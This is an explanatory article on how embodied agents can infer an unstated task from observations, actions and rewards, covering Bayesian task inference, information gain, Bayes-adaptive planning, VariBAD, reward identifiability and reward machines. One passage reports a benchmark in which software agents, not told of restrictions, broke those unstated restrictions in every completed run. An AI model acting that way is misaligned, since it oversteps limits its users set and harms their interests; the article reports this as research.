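# How an embodied agent can infer its task when it is given no instruction

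## What does it mean to have a task but no instruction?

Task inference is the problem of working out what a task is while carrying it out. An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world through a body or a controlled character. It faces this problem whenever something counts as success and nobody has stated what. A robot may have to find out which arrangement of objects brings a reward, or a game character may have to find out what ends the level. People face the same problem when they start a video game without a manual or try to be useful in a stranger's kitchen. The *target* is the state or outcome that counts as success, whether or not anyone has told the agent about it.

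An embodied agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The action changes the world, and the agent receives a new observation. Sometimes the environment also returns a *reward*, a number that signals success or failure. Actions vary in size. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to act as embodied agents. In its robot-arm tasks, an action is a list of seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one that opens or closes the gripper. In its household tasks, a single action can be as large as finding a hand towel. The agent's record of its observations, actions and rewards so far is its *interaction history*.

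In many recent systems, a *vision-language model* chooses the agent's actions. The model is trained on images and text, and it can describe a scene and reason about it in words. By itself it only turns an input into an output, so it needs software, called the *harness*, to supply its observations, memory and tools and to carry out its actions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly defines an agent harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

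### The usual set-up, and what remains without the instruction

Researchers model the loop as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. However, a robot rarely sees the whole state, since its camera does not show places like the inside of a closed drawer. A *partially observable* Markov decision process therefore adds a set of observations and a rule that links each state to what the agent sees in it. Because a single image leaves so much out, the agent also has to use its history. For example, it can expect a spoon in the drawer because it saw one there ten steps ago.

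Chen and colleagues add a language instruction L that specifies the goal. Their full description consists of states, actions, observations, the transition rule, the observation rule, L and the reward function. The reward is generally 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at success or when the steps run out. The agent follows a policy, π(a | L, h), which gives the probability of choosing action a given instruction L and history h. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. *SRPO* (2025), a method for training robot models, uses the same setup, with a goal description as input to the policy and a reward that usually comes only at the end. Such infrequent rewards are called *sparse*, and they make learning difficult even when the agent is given its goal.

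The agent reads the instruction L to learn what to do, and the reward function checks the state against L. If the agent no longer receives L, the test for success can stay the same, but the policy becomes π(a | h). The agent still has its observations, its actions, any rewards it receives, and its prior knowledge, but it cannot see the test. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even in ordinary reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward, the agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the function that computes them.

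In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the history holds only past observations and actions. Rewards drive the training, but the agent does not need them to identify its target because it has the instruction L. Without L, rewards are evidence about the target, so the history must include them too and becomes h = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …). Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, call this dependence on past rewards a subtle but important generalisation of the usual formalism.

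The same paper, by Humplik and colleagues, fits the missing instruction into existing mathematics by treating the task, w, as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. The environment draws w from a distribution p(w) over possible tasks at the start, then holds it fixed while the rest of the state changes. An unstated target is hidden in the same sense as the contents of the drawer, except that the agent cannot open anything to look at it directly. The agent can instead hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate target. The belief before any interaction is the *prior*, and Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior* as the history grows. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reserves the term "task inference" for this step, from what the agent has seen so far to a posterior over tasks. If the task is the only thing hidden, the best possible agent needs only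 the current state and its belief to choose an action.

This result depends on p(w), a list of possible tasks with a probability for each. In the laboratory, the experiment's designer writes the list, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't have one. Even with a list, the exact belief is too hard to compute in all but the simplest cases, as Humplik and colleagues acknowledge.

### Who fixes the target

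Withholding L from the agent leaves open where the test for success comes from. In the central case, it comes from the environment, which has a fixed win condition that nobody has stated. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small turn-based games without stated rules, in which a level ends when the player meets a condition that the player has to discover. The prompt for the official tests includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." An agent with this prompt knows that a target exists but not what it is, so an agent with "no instruction" can still receive some words. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version, in which a hidden feature, such as being blue, determines which objects bring a reward. In such environments, a guess about the target is right or wrong, and the agent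 can test it by acting further.

The target can also be a wish that a person has not voiced. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The two share a reward function that depends on a parameter θ. Only the human observes θ, and the robot starts with a prior over its values. The robot should serve the human's wish without adopting it. For example, someone's behaviour in the morning may reveal a desire for coffee, and the robot should learn to provide coffee without coming to want any itself. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes the same assumption, that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not.

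The reasoning about a hidden win condition also applies to a hidden wish, with θ in place of w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two-player game reduces to a partially observable decision process with a single actor, and that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The evidence is different, though, because the robot's policy in their model takes in states and both players' past actions, but no rewards. The robot gets no signal when it guesses a person's wish correctly, so it must infer the wish from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier "hidden-goal" model by Fern and colleagues, which treats the human as part of the environment. When the human is a player, he or she has a reason to teach the robot, even by acting less efficiently than an expert would when alone.

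A person's possible wishes are also harder to list than the win conditions of a small game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies of such assistance games had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person may also want nothing at the moment. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) allows for this in its prompt for a household robot at someone's desk. The prompt gives the model recent camera frames and a memory of the person's past activities, and lets it answer that no task is currently appropriate.

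Where nobody has set a target, the agent has to invent one. Colas and colleagues call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Each goal that an autotelic agent generates comes with its own function for measuring progress. Mai, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CuES*, begin with a software environment that has states, actions and a transition rule and deliberately no reward. Their system explores it with a preference for untried actions, turns what it finds into tasks, and carries out each task again to check that it is possible. This is a different problem from inferring a target. An invented goal may be impossible or useless, but it cannot be mistaken, because there is no fact about the target for it to miss. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Mai and colleagues want the invented tasks to resemble those on which the agent will later be judged, and that brings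 an outside standard back in.)

Some methods for this problem still apply to the core case. For example, Colas and colleagues note that researchers often use a bonus for novelty or surprise to give an agent something to pursue while the real rewards are sparse. However, the bonus carries no information about the target. It draws the agent towards unfamiliar states, but a familiar state may satisfy the win condition.

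### Missing and vague instructions

A vague instruction has several reasonable readings, but an agent with no instruction has nothing to interpret. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) creates vague household instructions by deleting either the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere", and lets the agent flag the request as unclear. Even that request greatly narrows the possible tasks, since it rules out others such as mopping the floor. How vague an instruction is can also depend on the room. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) examines whether an instruction is ambiguous in a particular place, using about 22,000 annotated instructions for more than 700 real scenes. For example, a request for "the cup" is clear when there is one cup but unclear when there are three.

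Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two conditions directly in *AM-Bench*, though they used software tasks rather than embodied ones. They rewrote each of 48 tasks with some of the information vague or missing. In one task, the agent had to give an exact count of the lines in a file. In the vague version it had to produce a suitable summary, and in the version with a missing goal the request identified the file but not what to produce. Across five models and four harnesses, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal.

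The last figure is a poor guide to what an agent can infer by acting, because the evaluator scored each run only after it ended, so no reward could steer the agent towards the target, and nobody answered its questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing every run in which the agent asked for clarification with the same system's average result on the fully specified task. Success rose to 31.6% for ambiguous goals and 36.6% for missing ones, which reverses the order. A plausible reason is that a missing goal is hard to overlook, whereas an agent given a vague one can settle on one reading without noticing that it made a choice.

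An instruction can also restrict how an agent reaches its goal. When Huang and colleagues kept the goal but removed the restrictions, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents completed 77.5% of the runs and broke the unstated restrictions in every completed run. An embodied agent with no instruction is given neither the goal nor the restrictions, so even if it finds the target, it may not know what it must leave alone on the way.

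### Three sources of information

An agent without an instruction can draw on assumptions about how rewards work, background knowledge, and its interaction history. Suppose a red mug and a blue mug sit on a kitchen counter in front of a robot, below an empty shelf. A chime will sound if the robot does the right thing, but nobody has told it what that is. The robot puts the red mug on the shelf, and nothing happens. It then puts the blue mug beside the red one, and the chime sounds.

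The history alone fits many targets: the blue mug on the shelf, both mugs on the shelf, an empty counter, or just two completed movements. Background knowledge makes some of these more likely than others, because people clear counters more often than they care where one blue mug goes. Before the chime, though, the same knowledge would have made washing the mugs or filling them with coffee seem just as likely. If the chime marks only the completion of the task, the silence after the red mug is to be expected when the target is both mugs on the shelf. If it also marks progress, the silence is evidence against this target and for the blue mug alone. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on what it assumes about the reward, but those assumptions alone would never have led it to the mugs.

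Humplik and colleagues' formula for the posterior combines background knowledge, which shapes the prior p(w); assumptions about rewards, which determine how probable each reward is under each candidate task; and the history, which supplies the rewards and states that occurred.

Real agents go wrong when they rely too heavily on one source of information and neglect the others. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists, among the common failures, that the models mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training. An agent can also use only the history it still has, which depends largely on the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report, the same model at the same reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning between turns and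 condensed long conversations. These scores reflect both finding the aim of a game and reaching it, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from inferring the aim.

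## How can a record of actions, observations and rewards reveal the task?

A record of actions, observations and rewards helps identify the task because some tasks make that record more probable than others do. Those tasks become more probable and the others less so, and Bayes' rule gives the size of each change.

### The update

Let g be a candidate target and h the history so far, and suppose for simplicity that the agent sees the whole state s at each step. The posterior is

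p(g | h) = p(g) p(h | g) / Σ p(g′) p(h | g′),

where the sum runs over every candidate g′. The *likelihood* p(h | g) is the probability of the whole history if g is the target. Each step adds three factors to it, for the agent's choice of action, the reward and the next state:

p(h | g) = p(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, g) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, g).

Here s₀ is the starting state, which does not depend on the target, and ∏ stands for the product over all steps.

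The action factor drops out. The agent cannot see g, so it chooses from the history alone, and π(aₜ | hₜ) has the same value for every candidate. A number that multiplies the top and bottom of a fraction equally cancels. The next-state factor cancels too whenever the target has no effect on how the world moves: a mug lands on a shelf in the same way whether or not it belongs there. That leaves

p(g | h) ∝ p(g) ∏ p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, g),

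where ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent takes each candidate's prior, multiplies it by the probability which that candidate gave to each reward that occurred, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Humplik and colleagues keep the next-state factor in their version because some targets affect what happens next. In their Numpad environment, a rolling robot has to visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a hidden order. The tiles light up while the robot follows the order and go dark when it makes a mistake, so the lights are evidence about the target even at steps without a reward.

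The agent's actions still matter because they determine which rewards it sees, but choosing an action is no evidence that the action was right. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when a model overlooks this. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can rightly conclude that the prize is there. Later, the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, when the correct probability is still one half.

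Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*. The faulty posterior contains an extra factor, the probability that someone who knew the task would have acted that way. This factor should be left out for actions the model generated itself, but kept for a person's actions. Keeping it is how the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game can learn what a person wants without receiving any reward.

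### A worked example

Suppose an agent can pick up objects in three colours (blue, red and green) and three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder). Objects that match a hidden rule bring a reward of 1, and all others bring 0. The rule is either one of six single features, such as "blue", or one of nine colour-and-shape pairs, such as "blue cube". The agent expects simple rules, so it gives the single-feature rules a combined prior of 0.8 and the pairs 0.2. Each single-feature rule starts at 0.8/6 ≈ 0.133, and each pair at 0.2/9 ≈ 0.022.

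The agent picks up a blue cube and receives a reward. Under each rule, a reward was either certain or impossible, so every reward factor in the formula is 1 or 0. Only "blue", "cube" and "blue cube" remain possible. Their priors add up to 0.289, and dividing each by that sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Because the reward was equally likely under all three rules, "blue" is still six times as probable as "blue cube", as it was before the reward.

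| Rule | Prior | After a reward for the blue cube | Then a reward for a blue sphere | Or no reward for a blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.13 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| "cube" | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.86 |
| "blue cube" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.14 |
| the other 12 rules together | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare possible next tests, the agent needs a measure of its uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*, H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), which is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The *information gain* of an action is the expected fall in entropy from taking the action and seeing its result:

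IG(a) = H(now) − Σ p(r | a) · H(after seeing r),

where the sum runs over the possible rewards r.

After the blue cube brings a reward, the entropy over the three rules is 1.31 bits. A blue sphere will bring a reward only if the rule is "blue", which has probability 0.46. If it does, the entropy falls to zero. If it doesn't, "cube" has probability 0.86 and "blue cube" 0.14, which leaves 0.59 bits. The expected entropy after the test is 0.54 × 0.59, or 0.32 bits, so testing the blue sphere is expected to provide about 1 bit of information. Testing a red cube would provide the same amount, because it separates "cube", which also has probability 0.46, from the other two rules.

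To distinguish between the three remaining rules, the agent needs a test for which they predict different results. Picking up another blue cube would not change its posterior, because all three rules predict a reward. Picking up a red sphere would not change it either, because none of them does.

Before the first success, the best test changes both features at once. If the blue cube had brought no reward, a blue sphere would have been worth 0.76 bits and a red sphere 0.97, because the red sphere has two new features instead of one. Sawyer and colleagues likewise describe the optimal strategy in their own coloured-object tasks as trying new features until something works, then changing one feature at a time.

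### Exploring and earning at the same time

An agent trying only to learn the rule should stop picking up blue cubes, but one trying to collect rewards may have good reason to continue. If blue cubes never run out, it can collect a reward at every step without ever learning whether colour or shape was responsible.

The value of a test therefore depends on what the agent can do with the answer. Suppose the agent has one pick left in this room and must then commit to a single kind of object for k picks in another room, which contains only blue spheres and red cubes. If it takes a blue cube now, it gets 1 for certain but has to guess in the next room, for an expected total of 1 + 0.46k. If it tests a blue sphere now, it expects only 0.46 from that pick but will choose correctly in the next room with probability 0.92, for an expected total of 0.46 + 0.92k. With one pick in the next room, the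 blue cube is slightly better (about 1.5 against 1.4). With two picks, the test is better (2.3 against 1.9), although it gives the agent about 1 bit of information whether the next room allows one pick or two.

The *Bayes-adaptive* approach, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work on sequential experiments in the 1950s, makes this calculation for every step at once. The planner treats the agent's belief b about its target as part of the state, so each situation is a pair (s, b), where s describes where things are. An action changes both. The planner averages the reward for each action over the possible targets, weighted by their probabilities under b, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total over the time available. It needs no separate bonus for curiosity. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) notes that the resulting policy reduces uncertainty "only insofar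 as" this raises the expected return.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such an agent typically gets less reward early on than one that knows the task, because it has to explore first. It can judge how useful an answer is only if its model connects that answer to future rewards. *OPINE-World* (2026), which uses Bayesian guidance to explore the games of ARC-AGI-3, found that extra exploration did not help in some games, especially when it addressed uncertainties unrelated to the goal. An agent that does not yet know the goal often cannot tell which uncertainties are relevant.

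The main obstacle is computation, because the planner has to consider every belief the agent might come to hold, and after a few steps there are far too many. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes exact solutions as infeasible except in a few special cases. A common shortcut is *posterior sampling*, whose simplest form is called Thompson sampling. The agent draws one candidate task from its posterior, acts for a whole episode as if it were the true task, then updates the posterior and draws again. The agent therefore has to plan for only one known task at a time. The same paper reports that a language agent built from these steps kept the method's efficient exploration.

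Posterior sampling can waste many steps, though. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts in one corner and has to find an unmarked goal cell. Each step gives a reward of -0.1, except on the goal cell, where the reward is 1. Each visited cell that isn't the goal drops out of the posterior. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining cells in an efficient order, while an agent using posterior sampling picks one cell, walks straight to it, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already visited. With 15 steps per episode, the Bayes-optimal agent matched the performance of an agent that knew the goal by the second episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes to do so.

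### Training a network to do the inference

In 2019, two groups trained neural networks to approximate this calculation instead of doing it exactly. Both used *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent practises on many tasks from the same family so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, inferring the task makes the problem easier, because once the agent has identified the task, it only needs a policy that can handle several known tasks.

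Researchers who design training tasks know what each one is, so Humplik and colleagues used the tasks as labels to train a *belief network* to predict the task from the history. They gave the network's internal representation to a separate network that chose the actions. In each training episode, the computer first drew a task w and then generated a history h from it. Among all episodes with the same history, the true tasks therefore occur in the proportions given by the posterior. Minimising the average log loss, −log b(w | h), moves the belief network's predictions towards those proportions without anyone having to compute them. The labels are needed only in training. Because the action factor cancels, the belief network can also learn from histories produced by earlier versions of the policy.

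Numpad was the researchers' hardest test. The hidden order could contain up to four neighbouring tiles, which allowed 704 possible tasks, and they trained on 90% of them. The robot received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each correct part of the sequence, and had to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. It sometimes saw part of the answer in training, but never in the evaluation. Once it had found two tiles, it sensibly expected the third to be next to the second. Agents whose belief network learned from full task descriptions did best. Even with more than 600 training tasks, performance did not carry over fully to the held-out tasks.

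VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, does without task labels. A network called the *encoder* reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, m, which stands for the task. A second network, the *decoder*, has to predict the states and rewards of the entire episode from m, including steps that the agent has not yet taken. At each step, training raises

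E[log p(episode | m)] − KL(new belief ‖ previous belief).

The expectation E is over values of m drawn from the new belief, so the first term favors good predictions. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term discourages changes of belief that do not improve the predictions. The policy receives the whole belief, including its uncertainty, and uses reward to learn when to explore.

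From the third episode onwards, VariBAD did as well on the grid as the agent that knew the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested it on simulated bodies that had to discover, for example, whether to run forwards or backwards. Of the methods they compared, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode. RL², a 2016 method, feeds past actions and rewards into a network with memory, without specifying how the network should use them. PEARL, which works much like posterior sampling, performed well only from the third episode.

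RL² does not use an explicit belief about the task, but its network may still infer the task internally. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied networks with memory on prediction problems and *bandits*, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and the internal computations of the two were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

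Later work used transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) summarises the theory for a transformer that has learned to predict the best action from a record of past interaction. In effect, the transformer forms a posterior over tasks, samples one, and follows the best policy for it. The proof assumes ideal conditions, such as unlimited training data.

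*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether trained transformers behave this way. In a bandit, the order of past results should make no difference, because the update multiplies the same factors in any order. For the kinds of reward tested, the individual values should not matter either, as long as each option's number of tries and total reward stay the same. And an agent that has made full use of its evidence should not expect its own simulated future results to shift its choices in any particular direction. The models failed every test of the first two properties and nearly every test of the third. Redesigning the network to ignore order did not fix the other failures.

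Some of the same models earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling in one type of bandit, so good performance is weak evidence that an agent holds a correct posterior. Chen, Du and colleagues used 5,000 samples per test, enough to detect small deviations, so their very low p-values show that the inference is inexact but not that the errors are large. Their result is compatible with that of Mikulik and colleagues, who had found only an approximate match in a different kind of network.

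Researchers have since applied these ideas to language-model agents. *Align While Search* (2025) uses the Bayes-adaptive framing in two household simulators, where the agent may not know where objects are or which containers are open. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on series of up to three attempts at the same task. The model wrote a reflection after each failure, and rewards from later attempts counted towards earlier actions, so a failed attempt could still be rewarded if it produced useful information. With the same number of training attempts, success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated web shop. The general aim of each of these tasks is known, so the gains are evidence of better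 exploration but provide little evidence about finding a hidden target.

### What the history cannot settle

The update can only shift probability among the candidates on the agent's list. Suppose the true rule in the coloured-object example is "anything but red", which is not among the fifteen. After a blue cube and then a blue sphere bring rewards, the agent becomes certain that the rule is "blue". It then expects zero information gain from every further test, so it has no reason to try the green objects that would prove it wrong.

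Trained networks have a similar weakness. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that when a task lies outside the training family, the encoder will make wrong inferences and the policy may be unable to interpret the belief it receives. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the underlying problem as neutrality towards ambiguity, which means that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain they were. The paper trains agents to behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge.

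Even with a complete list, several targets may fit the same history. An agent that has only picked up blue cubes can't tell whether its target is "blue" or "cube". In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward.

Some ambiguities remain however much the agent explores, depending on what it can observe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a way of changing a reward function that never changes the best policy. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, or *potential*, to each state, and add the difference in potential to each step's reward:

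R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a mug on a shelf, which ends the episode. If every state in which it holds the mug has a potential of 0.5, all other states have 0, and there is no discounting, the robot now gets 0.5 for picking up the mug, 0.5 for putting it on the shelf, and −0.5 for putting it down anywhere else. The total for success is still 1, and picking the mug up and putting it down again earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change that preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

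A robot can tell these two schemes apart as soon as it picks up the mug if it sees the reward after each step, but not if it sees only the total for each episode. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that even the exact totals of all possible episodes leave two things undetermined: potential-based changes of this kind, with a potential of zero at the start, and the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach.

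Behaviour reveals even less about the task. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions produce the same behaviour, no method of analysis can tell them apart from the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this limit for a standard model of a slightly random expert. The expert's behaviour determines the reward except for potential-based changes and changes to steps that the expert never takes. This limit affects a robot that watches a person more than one that receives rewards itself.

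The ambiguity is often harmless until the situation changes. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent does not need the exact reward function if all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour, as "blue" and "cube" do while there are blue cubes to pick up. They also prove that if actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward function inferred from behaviour in the old one may be practically unconstrained wherever the effects differ.

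Sparse rewards create a more immediate difficulty. Until the first success, every observed reward is zero, and a zero can only eliminate candidates. Suppose the agent with the coloured objects tries a blue cube, a red sphere and a green cylinder, and receives no reward. These failures rule out all six single-feature rules and three of the others. The probability of each of the remaining six rises from 0.022 to 0.17, but the evidence does not favour any of them over the others. In principle, five more failures could eliminate all but one rule before the agent received any reward, but that rule would be correct only if the agent's list of candidates included the true one.

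Elimination is also slow when each possible goal is very specific. If only one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements of a room is correct, and the agent can test only one at a time, the first test is expected to yield only about 0.01 bits of information, and the agent will need around 500 tests on average to find the correct arrangement. Until it receives a reward, the agent has only its prior for favoring some of the remaining arrangements over others.

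## What does it help to know in advance about how rewards are given?

Knowing how rewards are given can let an agent rule out candidate targets before it acts, and it affects how much the agent can conclude from each reward or lack of reward. For example, suppose a lock opens when the agent presses three of its five buttons, each once, in the right order. There are 60 possible orders. If nothing happens until a whole attempt is right, each failure rules out one order, and the agent needs about 30 three-press attempts on average. If a light comes on after every correct press and wrong presses do no harm, it needs at most 12 presses: five to find the first button, four for the second and three for the third. The agent must know what the light means to search this way.

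### What a reward or a zero implies

In many environments, the only reward comes when the task is complete, and the episode then ends. An agent that knows this can rule out every situation it has already been in as the target, because reaching the target would have ended the episode. It can't rule out the actions it took along the way, since a necessary step may bring no reward. When the reward comes, the agent knows that its last action completed the task, but not which earlier actions were necessary. It knows even less if the reward is a score that arrives after a fixed time, because it could have earned that score at any point.

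*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks in which some necessary steps bring no reward. In its grid game, four agents have to get past laser beams to reach the exits, and an agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. Reaching an exit brings a reward of 1, but getting past a beam brings nothing. Two algorithms designed to use subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better than a simpler method. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both depend on subgoals that bring rewards. On another map, they added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, and the agents learned much faster. The benefit shrank when the reward came a few steps after the crossing.

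Some environments subtract a small amount at every step, such as 0.1 in Zintgraf and colleagues' grid, so that faster solutions score higher. An ordinary unsuccessful step gets this penalty whichever candidate target is the right one. An agent that knows about the penalty can therefore treat −0.1 like a zero elsewhere, as a sign that it has not reached the target yet. Any other reward is evidence about the task; −0.05, for example, would suggest that the step had also earned 0.05.

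When a penalty ends the episode, the agent can infer that its last step caused the penalty. In the laser game, an agent that walks into a beam of another colour receives −1 and the episode ends. If the same step always has the same effect, one such ending is enough to learn what to avoid, though it reveals little about the target and isn't evidence that the earlier steps were wrong. An episode can also end in failure without a penalty. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated office where an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it. If the agent steps on a decoration, the episode ends with a reward of zero. Ordinary steps also bring zero, so only the ending reveals the mistake. The agent also needs to know whether the episode ended because time ran out. Otherwise, it may blame a harmless last step.

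Rewards often depend on an object's type, as with the colour-coded rewards in the test environment Animal-AI. If each of ten objects could separately bring a reward or not, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If the reward depends only on which of three types an object belongs to, there are 2³ = 8. The agent can then predict from one blue object whether the others will bring a reward. But in a game won by collecting every diamond, the first diamond brings nothing, so an agent that expects every useful object to bring a reward immediately would give up on diamonds too early.

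If the rule stays the same from level to level, the agent can use its posterior from one level as its prior for the next. A new layout can also help it distinguish between explanations that fit the old one equally well. In CoinRun, for example, a level with the coin somewhere other than the end would show whether the reward comes from getting the coin or reaching the end. Early levels can therefore serve as tutorials, as they do in ARC-AGI-3. If the agent repeats what won the first level and gets no reward, it has probably misunderstood the rule.

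### Reward machines

A reward can also depend on the order of events. In the coffee task, the agent gets a reward for reaching the office only if it has already fetched the coffee. An earlier visit without a reward therefore rules out only the sequence the agent tried, and the office could still be part of the target.

Toro Icarte and colleagues represent such tasks with *reward machines*, small automata whose states stand for stages of a task. A *labelling function* turns what happens in the environment into named events, such as "has key". An event can move the machine to another stage, and each move can give a reward. The table describes a reward machine for *DoorKey*, a grid game in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square.

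| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | The agent picks up the key | Has key | 0.2 |
| Has key | The agent loses the key | No key | −0.2 |
| Has key | The door opens | Door open | 0.3 |
| Door open | The agent reaches the green square | Finished | 1.0 |

A complete run earns 1.5 from the reward machine, while picking up the key and dropping it earns nothing. The agent chooses each action based on both its position and the current stage, so from the same spot it can head for the key in the first stage and the door in the second. A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it cannot represent a task that requires counting without an upper limit.

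This machine comes from *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4o to write reward machines. The model drafts a machine in response to one prompt and criticises the draft in response to another, over several rounds. It also writes short programs that detect the events. Agents trained with these machines did better than the alternatives on DoorKey. They also achieved nearly perfect rewards on three harder tasks, where agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or a curiosity bonus made no progress. In a world modelled on Minecraft, they learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond.

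However, the prompt for DoorKey states the mission, which is to pick up the key, unlock the door and get to the green square. ARM-FM therefore shows how much this structure helps an agent that already has it, but not that an agent could discover it.

An agent that tried to discover this machine from DoorKey's own rewards would leave out the key. The game rewards only reaching the green square, so the smallest machine that explains its rewards has one stage before the finish. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar example. An agent needs a key to enter a locked room with a toilet, and after going there it has to sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine records only whether the agent has reached the toilet. It omits the key because the key affects where the agent can go but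 not which actions bring a reward. Wu and colleagues infer a second automaton for such facts, called a *transition machine*, so that the target includes the visit to the toilet but treats the key only as a means to it.

Even a reward machine with only three stages and three kinds of event can have its stages connected in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways, before any rewards are chosen. To choose among so many candidates, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, prefer simple machines. Their system sorts the agent's records of events into successes, dead ends and incomplete attempts. It then looks for a simple machine that sorts them the same way, and searches again when a new record appears to contradict the current machine. It gives less weight to uncertain records because event detectors make mistakes. Agents using the learned machines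 performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones, and better than a neural network with memory.

This is real discovery, but the agent starts with a list of possible events, and the environment distinguishes success from failure. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses no event labels or rewards, but it requires information about the policy of someone already doing the task.

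### EMPA: explicit hypotheses about objects and winning

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that learns simple video games by testing explicit hypotheses about their rules. Each hypothesis covers how every class of object moves, what happens when objects of two classes touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten classes, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible hypotheses, and EMPA starts by treating them all as equally likely.

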